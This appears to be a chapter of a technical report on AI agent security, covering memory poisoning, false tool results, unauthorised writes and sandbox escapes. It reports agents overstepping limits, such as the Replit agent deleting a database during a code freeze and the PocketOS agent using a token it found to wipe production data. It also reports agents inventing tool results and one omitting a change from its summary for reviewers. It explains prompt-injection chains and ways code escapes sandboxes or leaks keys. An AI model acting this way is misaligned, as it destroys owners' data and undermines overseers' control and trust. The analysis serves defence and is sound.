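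*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which false information passes from one tool to another. In persistence, the original false entry stays in memory and is retrieved again later. In propagation, the agent acts on the entry and saves a record of what it did, which copies the falsehood into new entries, so deleting the original no longer removes it. The researchers added hostile text to a single tool result and followed it through 155 task sequences with five memory systems. None was immune, though they differed widely in how vulnerable they were.

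In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied how a hostile document can change an assistant's answer in a later session. The document contained a hidden request to save a false statement about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. They measured how often the assistant saved the statement, how often a related question in a new session retrieved it, and how often the retrieved statement influenced the answer.

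| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 95% | 85% |

*Rates from Pulipaka and colleagues, rounded, for assistants that write their own memories and for false memories about preferences, beliefs and behaviour.*

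Multiplying the three rates gives a rough estimate of how often the whole attack works. For GPT-5.5 it is 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%. The reported success rates for the complete attack range from 41% to 74% across the models. When the later question had nothing to do with the memory, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. Memories meant to change an agent's actions were harder to plant in some models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of them.

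Checking entries before the agent saves them helps against simple falsehoods. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,227 cases in which false facts, preferences, instructions or task states arrived from users, tool results or other agents. Without a defence, these false entries corrupted the later behaviour of ten models in 55% to 67% of cases. Consistency checks stopped many single false records but often missed falsehoods spread over several records. For example, one record might list a new server, another might describe it as faster, and a third might give its address. Each record is plausible alone, and the agent combines them only when somebody asks where to send the data.

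Correct memories already in an agent's store offer some protection against false ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an agent that retrieved only three memories at a time stored about 99% of the false entries, but these almost never changed its answers because good examples outweighed them. The attack worked more often as the agent retrieved more memories, up to ten. Tests that begin with an empty memory may therefore overstate the danger to somebody who has used an agent for a year.

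### Lies, honest errors and inventions

False information also passes through the context in the same way when nobody intends to deceive. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. They adopted its output wholesale, including its errors, and agents built on stronger models did so more completely. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that analyse images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before a tool returned a wrong result, and in 43 of these (14%) it changed to a wrong answer. This figure is rough because another model judged which results were wrong, and its judgements often differed between two rounds.

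The model can also invent a result. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes models that reported the outcome of a task without calling any tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 instead told the user that the necessary tool was missing. An invented result stays in the context, where later steps can treat it as real tool output.

The remedy depends on the cause of the false information. A few test questions with known answers may expose a faulty tool, because it doesn't adapt to checks. An attacker's tool can give false answers on selected subjects only, as the YoutubeSearch companion did, and pass every test on other subjects. If the model invented the result, the host's log contains no matching call.

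### Labels, second tools and signatures

One remedy is to label each result with its source or reliability. Yang, Song and colleagues attached such labels to false search results and told six models to take them into account. The models adopted 75.4% of the falsehoods without labels, 72.4% when the label named Wikipedia, and 71.1% when it named the social network X. Even a "Low" reliability label reduced the rate only to 70.3%, and a single model accounted for nearly half of that reduction.

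Labels work better with some models when they come with a firm rule. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside documents as untrusted and told the assistant never to form memories from marked text. The share of false memories that GPT-5.5 saved fell from 99.8% to 4.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none. But GPT-5.4 still saved 70% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 79%. A host that enforced the rule itself, through information-flow control, would not depend on the model following it. The host would have to keep the label when the agent summarises a document or saves a note, because otherwise the false information returns unlabelled in the next session.

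A second tool can catch errors that a label cannot. If two independent tools are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong only 1% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer even less often. Yang, Song and colleagues told models to verify conflicting results with further calls. Adoption of false results fell from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for calculation, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. These results probably understate the value of an independent check. The test altered every successful run of the code executor, so rerunning the program could not produce the right number.

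Independent sources are hard to guarantee. If a hostile companion tool changes the search terms before the agent sends them to two search engines, both will return matching results for the wrong search. Some information also has only one source. The owner's calendar is the only record of when she planned dinner, so a second calendar tool would read the same entry.

Signed results address a different weakness. The plugin uses a secret key to compute a code from the request, the result and the time, and the host can then check that nobody has changed any of them. *Tool Receipts* proposes receipts for tool calls as a way to detect invented results. A signature proves origin and not truth, so what it can reveal depends on where the falsehood began:

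| Origin of the falsehood | What the host finds when it checks |
|---|---|
| The model invents a result | No signed result exists |
| A later tool alters the result | The altered text does not match the signed original |
| An earlier tool alters the request | The signature is valid, but the signed request differs from what the user wanted |
| The tool makes an honest error | The signature is valid |
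| The tool itself lies | The signature is valid |

The signing key also needs protection, because another local plugin under the same account may be able to read it and sign false results. The host could avoid this by signing each result as it arrives, but its signature would show only that the result had not changed since then.

Even a valid signature covers only the tool's result, not the agent's answer. If the calendar returns a signed result of seven o'clock and the model writes nine, the host has to compare the answer with the result to find the mistake. That comparison is easy for a time of day, but checking whether three emails are "about the deadline" requires interpreting them, and the host would probably need another model to do that.

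## How agents change or delete data without authority

The owner can correct a wrong dinner time by sending her sister a second message. If the assistant had deleted her whole calendar, it might have had no way to restore it.

### Why writing differs from reading

A write can do all its damage in one call, whereas the harm from reading a private file usually comes from a later step, such as sending the contents to a stranger, which the host may still be able to block.

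Whether anyone can undo a write depends on what it leaves behind. Treat a write as a function w that turns one state of the data into another. Suppose two different earlier states lead to the same result:

w(s₁) = w(s₂), where s₁ ≠ s₂

When an agent overwrites or deletes data, nobody can tell from the result alone what was there before. Moving dinner to nine produces the same calendar entry whether it was originally at seven or eight, and deleting a database leaves the same result whatever it contained. Undoing such a change requires a copy made beforehand. Adding a record is easier to undo, because removing the record restores the earlier state, provided nobody has acted on it in the meantime.

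Repeating a write can also do harm. An agent that loses its connection can safely read a message again, but if it repeats a payment because the first confirmation never arrived, the owner may pay twice. Some services prevent this by giving each request a unique number and ignoring any request whose number they have already seen.

An unauthorised write is also hard to spot afterwards. A service's log typically records the credential, the operation, the time and whether the call succeeded, but not whether the credential's owner wanted the change. Because the agent uses a valid token from the owner's usual computer, monitoring that looks for failed logins or unfamiliar addresses won't detect the write.

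Such a write can go wrong in four main ways:

| What is wrong | Example | Why the call looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| The target | The assistant gives door access to an attacker's ID instead of the daughter's | The owner did ask it to give somebody access |
| The content | It moves dinner to nine when the owner said seven | It changes the right entry with the right tool |
| The time | It deletes old messages before the owner has finished copying them | The same call would have been fine a day later |
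| The agent's own configuration | It adds a plugin to the host's settings | Developers often ask agents to edit settings files |

An attacker can cause any of these, as in the Supabase demonstration, where the agent wrote private data into a ticket that a stranger could read. Ordinary mistakes can cause them too. Suppose an agent fails to create a folder, overlooks the error message, and then tries to move ten files into the folder one at a time. Because the folder does not exist, a common form of the move command renames each file to the folder's intended name. Each file replaces the one before it, so only the tenth remains, though all ten moves may report success.

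### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had called a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything, and SFist (2025) quotes another of his instructions, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". On 18 July Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had deleted his entire database.

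Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post: "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." A production database holds the data that a live application depends on, while a development database is for trying things out. Replit's setup let an agent in development write to production, so the agent did not have to steal a credential or exploit a bug. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and evidently nothing outside the model enforced it. By Ji and colleagues' definition, any write during the freeze was an escalation, because Lemkin's instructions allowed none.

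The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. According to the description The Stack quotes, Replit's rollback affects the whole development environment, including the user's own edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. Somebody who uses it to recover a deleted table may therefore also lose later work that they wanted to keep.

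Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it had "panicked instead of thinking" and had destroyed months of work. These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other answer, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback. The evidence for the deletion itself comes from the posts by Lemkin and Masad.

Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development from production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction, while planning-only mode helps only when the user has it switched on.

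### PocketOS: a domain token that could delete a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all volume-level backups in a single call to Railway, which hosted both. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

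The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes before they reach customers. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a block of storage). According to the summary of Crane's report on bubbles.town, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane as saying that the company did not know the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's API, including the operation that deletes volumes. He says the company would never have stored the token if it had known. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, Crane also says that Railway did not ask for confirmation or restrict the token to one environment.

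Any one of several missing separations could have prevented the loss. Railway could have limited the token to domains or to staging, PocketOS could have kept it out of the agent's reach, and Cursor could have stopped its agent from using a credential it had not been given for the task. Unlike the Replit agent, which received a production connection with its task, this agent found one on its own, so a "staging" label offered no protection.

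The incident took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and intervene. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost access to reservations and new sign-ups over a working weekend. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway recovered it later that week, apparently from off-site disaster backups that PocketOS could not access.

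Railway then applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely, which suggests that the delay had not covered this call. Tom's Hardware found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Most of the details about the agent come from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers, but Railway recovered the data and changed its policy, which supports his account of the deletion.

### A planted file that registers a plugin

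Changing an agent's own settings destroys nothing at first, but it can let an attacker do far more than delete data once. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file called AGENTS.md the firm had found in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex read files with this name when they start and follow them as project instructions. This file led an agent to try to install function-color, a known malicious package, but Forever Security's software stopped the installation before any code ran.

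The researchers then ran the file in an isolated virtual machine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that Codex follows such a file only in folders it trusts, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When given any task in that folder, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once.

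The change to the settings registered an MCP server, which is why its effects lasted:

1. Codex reads the planted file in one session and adds the attacker's plugin to its machine-wide settings.
2. The session ends, and the planted text disappears from the context.
3. The user opens Codex in another project, which contains nothing hostile.
4. Codex reads its settings and starts the plugin as a local program.

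In the fourth step, the host runs the command because it is in the settings. The model is not involved, so it cannot block the command even if it would now detect the trick. Editing one text file is therefore enough to run a program in every later session, normally with all the rights of the user's account.

Even an unreliable injection could therefore have a lasting effect. If a planted file succeeded in only 10% of sessions, and the sessions were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 sessions would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The new settings would then stay in force even if the user deleted the planted file, as *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) points out, so the user would have to remove the added entry and replace any exposed tokens.

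Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which presented a change of server address as the company's internal gateway. In about half of their tests, Claude Code made the change and sent its requests, along with the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. They could then use the account without running any code on the victim's computer. The server could also pose as the model in later sessions and send commands. (Reports differ on whether the 50% refers to the changed setting or to the full attack.)

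Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. It could have come from a web page, since Forever Security showed that a page can save such a file to Downloads without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* notes that Bleeping Computer, a security news site, checked a harmless demonstration of this. Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes. Its customers are companies, so this does not mean that half of all users do. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, adds that the firm sells monitoring for agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

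Attackers use configuration files against developers. Google Cloud describes a supposed coding challenge containing a malicious settings file that could run code when somebody opened the folder in an editor. Security scanners missed the file for several days.

### Who should protect the settings

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as designed. Neither company commented on the research, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*. Both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder and to leave approval prompts and the sandbox on.

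NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious code library that wrote an AGENTS.md file while Codex was preparing a project. The file led Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers. In response to the report, OpenAI concluded that this did not significantly increase the risk, because a compromised library can already run code. That reasoning is reasonable for a library, but it doesn't apply to a text file from a web page, which can't run anything by itself.

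A user's approval of a folder can also remain in effect after the files in it change. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, approving a folder covered every future change to its files by any contributor. Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports.

The "working as designed" argument is stronger for reading the file than for changing the settings. A host could follow a folder's coding guidelines and still refuse to let the model edit the list of plugins. Vaughan (2026) writes that in an earlier version of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, the model could write to the plugin settings without approval, and Kiro then loaded the new plugin automatically. In Codex, according to Vaughan, the operating system's sandbox blocks such a write. Forever Security's result seems to contradict this, but the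 researchers' sandbox and approval settings, which Help Net Security does not report, may explain the difference.

Organisations can also set limits in a separate Codex file that only an administrator can change. PromptArmor recommends using it to restrict both the plugin servers and the commands that start them. Restricting only the server names could let an attacker register a different command under a permitted name. These limits protect a company's computers better than a home laptop, where the user is also the administrator and may never have created the file.

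### Controls on writing and their limits

Hosts can make read-only access the default and require the user to enable each kind of write. A mistaken or injected call to delete data then fails. But the limit applies only to that connection. An agent with a read-only database plugin can still change or delete data if it can also run commands and finds a token with write access in a file. Most useful agents also need to write something at some point, and users may leave writing enabled after the task that required it.

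Separate credentials for development and production would have prevented the Replit deletion if the agent had had access only to the development one. The PocketOS case shows that this separation has to be enforced. The agent must be unable to read the production credential, and the provider must refuse the development credential for any operation on production data.

With staged changes, the agent prepares a change and another component or a person applies it. For example, a coding agent might open a pull request, or a mail assistant might save a draft. The reviewer should see the actual change, because the agent's summary can omit something, as it did in NVIDIA's test. The data can also change before the reviewer approves the proposal. If the agent proposes deleting the records of all customers without bookings and one of them then books, the system should recalculate the list or reject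 the old proposal.

Databases offer a quicker form of staging called a transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A host could let the agent delete records inside a transaction, count the deleted records, and commit the change only if the number is plausible. If the user asked the agent to remove one duplicate booking and the count is 4,000, the host cancels the transaction and the records remain. The count doesn't reveal whether the agent deleted the wrong booking. The host also can't cancel a transaction after committing it, and a transaction covers only operations inside the database. Railway's volume deletion removed the storage underneath the database, so a transaction could not have reversed it.

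Two-party approval requires a second person or system to confirm a dangerous operation. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege. The service itself has to enforce it, because a confirmation window in the host can't stop an agent that calls the service directly with a token, as the PocketOS agent did. The second party also needs its own credential and source of information. A second agent that reads the same misleading text may approve the same mistake, and a human approver can suffer from approval fatigue just as the user can.

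Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but only if the delay is long enough. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday. With a 48-hour delay, the deletion would be final before a business that closed for the weekend returned on Monday. The delay also provides little protection if the token that requests a deletion can cancel the waiting period.

### A snapshot behind the same token

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment. It protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete or alter it. Suppose a rental company takes a snapshot of its database every hour, and its agent has a token that lets it manage everything in the hosting account. The agent mistakenly deletes the database and its snapshots.

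| Copy | Most recent version | Can the token delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live database | Friday, 15:20 | Yes |
| Hourly snapshots | Friday, 15:00 | Yes |
| Old export on an office computer | Three months earlier | No |

The company expected to lose at most an hour of work, but it loses three months because the office export is the only copy left. Keeping 480 snapshots instead of 48 would not help, because the same token could delete them all.

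In general, let D(k) be the set of copies that credential k can delete, and let t(c) be the time when copy c was made. If somebody uses the credential to delete everything it can reach at time T, the period of lost work is

T − max { t(c) : c ∉ D(k) }

or, in words, the time since the newest copy outside the credential's reach. Now suppose the company also saves a copy at 02:00 each night in a second account, which the token cannot access. The same deletion costs it 13 hours and 20 minutes of work.

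PocketOS was in much the same position as the company in the table. According to bubbles.town, Railway stored volume backups in the same volume as the data, which fits Crane's report that one call deleted both. Local files can be even more exposed, because there is usually no hosting company with an off-site copy of what is on a personal computer. Vanlightly mentions Anurag Gupta, who lost files to Google's Gemini CLI while he was only trying it out.

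If the nightly backup job runs on the agent's computer with a credential that can delete old copies from the second account, an agent that finds the credential can delete them. It is safer for the second account to fetch the data with a read-only credential, or to accept new copies without letting the sender replace existing ones. Even then, if the account keeps only the seven newest copies, an agent that can add copies could cause the good ones to be deleted by submitting seven bad ones.

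Snapshots work best against deletions, which people tend to notice quickly. If an agent changes the return dates on a few bookings and nobody notices for ten days, all seven nightly snapshots contain the wrong dates. An older snapshot would still have the right dates, but restoring it would erase ten days of legitimate bookings. The company would have to compare the older snapshot with the current database and decide, booking by booking, which changes its staff had intended.

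## Sandboxes around tools and where they fail

Snapshots help people recover from a bad write. A sandbox can prevent some bad writes altogether, because it restricts the files, network addresses and processes that a plugin or a whole agent can reach. Products build this restriction from several layers:

| Layer | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path check | The plugin compares each file argument with an allowed folder | Requests for files outside the folder | Any route that skips the check |
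| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, the core of the operating system, applies rules to a process | Forbidden operations, even by a faulty or malicious plugin | Operations that the rules overlook, and programs outside the sandbox |
| Container | The code gets its own view of files, processes and network but shares the host computer's kernel | Access to anything outside that view | Flaws in the shared kernel |
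| Virtual machine | The code gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | Most attacks through the kernel | Flaws in the services that connect it to the host computer |
| Network allowlist | A filter refuses connections to destinations that are not on a list | Direct transfers to an attacker's server | Whatever an approved destination does with the data |
| Credential proxy | A service outside the sandbox holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests | Theft of a key by code in the sandbox | Misuse of the key through the proxy |

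The path check offers the least protection because it is part of the plugin's own code, and the author of a malicious plugin would leave it out. The other layers work outside that code.

Products often combine isolation methods. Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code, puts a container inside a microVM (a small, fast-starting virtual machine) and filters traffic outside both, according to Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox*. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's computer. A DZone writer who tested it for two weeks reports that the agent could see one project folder and no API keys, but could still make authenticated calls through a proxy.

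A layer also has to be switched on. Vercel gives its sandboxes unrestricted internet access until the customer sets a network policy.

### A folder limit that the Git server ignored

Anthropic's official Git plugin, mcp-server-git, lets an agent inspect and change projects managed with Git. A user can start it with a setting that limits it to one project. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that an attacker could exploit through a prompt injection, for instance in a project's documentation:

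- **CVE-2025-68145:** The server took the project's location from each call and never compared it with the user's setting.
- **CVE-2025-68143:** The tool for creating a project worked in any folder on the computer.
- **CVE-2025-68144:** Two tools passed their arguments straight to the Git program, which could treat them as options, including one that overwrites a file.

An agent that followed the injected instructions could read private files into its context or delete them. The plugin had no direct way to send the files to an attacker, so stealing them required another tool.

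Adding Anthropic's Filesystem server made the flaws more serious. That plugin can write files but not run programs. Git's settings, though, can name commands for Git to run during routine operations. An agent with both plugins could write those settings through the Filesystem plugin and trigger the commands through the Git plugin, running code with the user's rights. Reviewing each plugin's tools separately would have revealed no tool for running commands. Many code editors can also write files, so the attack did not require the Filesystem server. Cyata advises users to check which plugins run together.

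Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025. The repaired version makes the comparison with the permitted path that OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes as missing. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), it also rejects arguments that look like options and checks that the rest refer to a real version of the project. Both records give 2025.12.17 as the repaired version, but Cyata gives 2025.12.18, so the later one is the safer minimum.

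Cyata first reported the path problem on 24 June 2025, and the report was marked "informative" the next day. A second report, on 6 July, added file overwriting and code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it in September. The first report had already shown that the folder limit did not work, but Anthropic apparently needed to see worse consequences before accepting the case.

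The severity rating also depends on which version of CVSS, the standard severity scale, is used. The Hacker News (2026) lists version 3 scores of 8.1 and 7.1 out of 10 for CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145, which count as high. Under version 4, the scores are 6.4 and 6.3, which count as medium.

### Project files that other programs run

An operating-system sandbox around the Git server would have kept its file operations inside the project even without a working path check. But files inside a project can also be dangerous, because other programs on the computer read them and sometimes run them.

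*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring such agents.

One of the Cursor flaws involved Python projects, which often contain their own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The sandbox let the agent change files in the project, including this copy. Cursor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, then looked for interpreters and ran the altered one. The agent's code therefore ran outside the sandbox, even though the agent never exceeded its file permissions.

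| Product | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran an interpreter that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | The rules protected Git's settings only in a folder with the usual name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a settings file in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task file that the agent had written | Google downgraded the report |
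| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed every system feature that its list did not forbid | Google downgraded the report |
| Codex | An approved Git command could have harmful side effects, depending on its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's privileged background service | Fixed, according to the series, though vendors disputed it |

*Findings of Cohen and colleagues.*

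The first four cases all depend on a file in the project. NVIDIA recommends blocking writes outside the project folder because some files there, such as shell startup files, run automatically. These cases show that a project can contain such files too.

The other three have different causes. Antigravity's list of forbidden features violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so any dangerous feature its developers overlooked remained available. Codex approved a command by its name, although the command's effects also depended on the arguments, the folder and Git's settings. Docker describes a case, disclosed by Pillar in January 2026, in which Cursor's list of approved commands did not prevent something outside the list from running.

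In the Docker finding, a service runs outside the sandbox with more rights than the agent, so an agent that can send it requests can use it to do things the sandbox forbids. Pillar Security reports that one vendor paid for the finding but classified it as informational and declined to assign a CVE number, because its default settings block access to such services. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explains the risk. The first vendor's reply is reasonable for users who keep the default, but less helpful for developers who build containers and so have a reason to allow the connection.

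Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because the flaws were difficult to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a project that contained a prompt injection. This makes an attack less likely but no less serious if it succeeds, and many developers routinely open other people's projects.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that helper programs run under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and that users approve any change to files that can start programs. These approvals could produce many prompts, since developers often ask agents to edit build scripts and tests. They also suggest recording whether each file came from a person, the original project or the agent, so that a host could prompt only about files the agent had touched.

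An agent in a virtual machine can still run programs on the host computer if the two share the project folder. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a flaw, CVE-2026-121614, that let the sandbox change a project's Git settings to name a program. When the user later ran certain Docker commands, Git started that program on the host computer. Docker fixed this in version 0.50.0.

### Escapes from the runtime

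Sandboxed code can also break out directly. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail, runs model-written Python code in a container with no network access. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of a data-security firm, found that a malicious document could make Copilot start this Python environment, escape from the container to the underlying machine, and open a two-way connection to the attacker. The escape also opened a path to the victim's Microsoft 365 data. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8. SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) reports that the head of the group discussed it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

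The two-way connection makes this worse than an ordinary prompt injection, where the attacker normally has to write the text in advance and hope it suits the situation. Here the attacker needed the document only once, and could then read the assistant's replies and send new prompts.

If there is a second barrier, such as a virtual machine, an attacker using this class of escape needs another flaw to get past it. Operators can also keep user data and credentials off the machine that runs the container, so that an attacker who escapes would find little to steal there.

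Virtual machines also have weaknesses, because the services that share files with the host computer run outside them. In September 2026 Docker disclosed CVE-2026-77179, which affected Docker Sandboxes on Macs. The file-sharing service could follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) out of the shared folder, so code in the virtual machine could read or change files elsewhere on the Mac. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4, the highest of the 12 that stack.watch lists for the product in 2026.

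Docker's command for copying files had a similar fault, CVE-2026-103916. Code in the sandbox could plant a link in the shared folder, and when the user next copied a file, the command followed the link with the user's permissions. According to Docker's release notes, the command has blocked such links since version 0.51.0.

### Approved servers that pass data on

Even if code never leaves the sandbox, it may be able to send data out. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that a microVM alone cannot stop code from leaking data, probing internal services or using any credentials it finds. "Isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences," he writes. (Egress is outgoing traffic.)

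Tuttle's company, Vercel, checks the destination's name when the sandbox starts an encrypted connection, and refuses the connection if the name is not on the customer's list. In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a way around this check. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) outlines the method. The sandbox connects only to an approved server, but sends it a specially made digital certificate. In processing the certificate, that server contacts a second server, which the attacker controls, and the request carries the stolen data.

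This happens because the filter checks only the first connection. The approved server acts as a confused deputy when something the sandbox sent causes it to contact addresses that the sandbox is not allowed to contact.

Vercel had no fix when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. AIR's technology chief, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had asked for more time because it was unclear how to repair the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman's explanation is plausible because Vercel doesn't control how other companies' servers handle certificates. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule out that someone had.

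The finding came about six weeks after a public test of the same product. Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 per report, and up to $1 million in total, for breaking the sandbox's isolation between 18 August and 1 September. Finding no flaws in those two weeks would not have shown that the sandbox had none.

Docker's allowlist filtered web connections but not DNS lookups, which translate a site's name into a network address. Code in the sandbox could hide data in a name, and the lookup would carry it to whoever ran the name server for that domain. NVIDIA recommends sending lookups only to trusted name servers. Those servers also have to apply the allowlist, because one that forwards every request, as Docker's did, still lets the data out.

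According to GitLab (2026), an agent in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face also reached the internet through an approved destination, a vulnerable package proxy.

### A key sent to an address nobody approved

A credential proxy is supposed to let an agent use a key without being able to read it. In Docker Sandboxes, the developer stores the key on the host computer. The agent sends a request with a placeholder, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves.

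The proxy also needs a list of destinations that may receive the key. This list comes from a kit, a packaged configuration for an agent. When a kit from an outside author first requests a credential, the developer sees the service and its addresses and can approve or decline.

Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* reports that a kit could keep this approval and then have the key sent elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that this was possible because Docker saved the list of approved addresses but never used it again. For each request, the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service by name, then sent the key to whatever addresses the current version of the kit listed.

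Peyton Kennedy, the Endor Labs researcher who found the flaw, tested it with a dummy key. He approved a kit that listed only Anthropic's address, then replaced it with one that listed his own test server. Docker showed no new prompt when he next created a sandbox, and the proxy sent the dummy key to his server. Even deleting the sandbox did not cancel the approval. This is the stale-approval problem again, except that Docker had recorded exactly what the developer agreed to.

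Docker introduced the flaw with the consent system in version 0.43.0, on 15 September 2026, and fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. PCQuest reports that the new version enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and OAuth credentials, and advises developers to replace keys that may have leaked. Developers could not easily tell from Docker's log whether a key had leaked, because the log recorded the connection as allowed but did not mention that the proxy had added a key. The provider's billing and usage records are a better place to look.

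No attacks were known when Docker disclosed the flaw. Thirteen built-in integrations share the affected code, although Kennedy tested only the one for Anthropic. Stored keys are available to every sandbox on the computer by default, so a malicious kit could expose a key that the developer also uses for other projects.

Kennedy and Docker disagree about the severity of the flaw. Under CVSS 3.1, Kennedy first scored it at 9.3, then lowered this to 8.2 because the developer has to fetch the malicious kit, which counts as a local attack. Under CVSS 4.0 he scores it at 6.9, while Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) lists Docker's score as 5.6. Docker's score is lower because it leaves out harm to the account that the key opens, although that harm is the main reason to steal a key. A developer deciding how urgently to update would learn more from checking what the stored keys permit than from either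 score.

Keys can also leak into the sandbox. In April 2026, Daytona, which runs hosted sandboxes, received a report that code inside a sandbox could obtain a credential from incoming requests (Daytona, 2026). The credential had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. Daytona changed its proxy to remove the credential before a request reaches the sandbox, and fully deployed the fix less than five hours after the report.

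### How authority crosses an intact boundary

In the Cursor, Vercel and Docker credential cases, the barrier around the code held. The harm came from a component outside the barrier that had its own privileges and acted on input from an untrusted party.

Let W be everything that sandboxed code can influence, such as project files, requests and certificates. For each component c outside the sandbox, let I(c) be the inputs it acts on and R(c) its rights. If R(s) is what the sandbox itself permits, the code can reach at most

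R(s) ∪ ⋃ { R(c) : I(c) ∩ W ≠ ∅ }

or, in words, its own rights plus those of every outside component that acts on something it can influence. In the Cursor example, R(s) covers the project folder. The Python extension has the rights of the user's account and runs a file from that folder, so the code can reach the whole account. This is an upper limit, because many components check their input or do nothing dangerous with it. It also covers only one step, since a component that the code has reached may in turn influence others.

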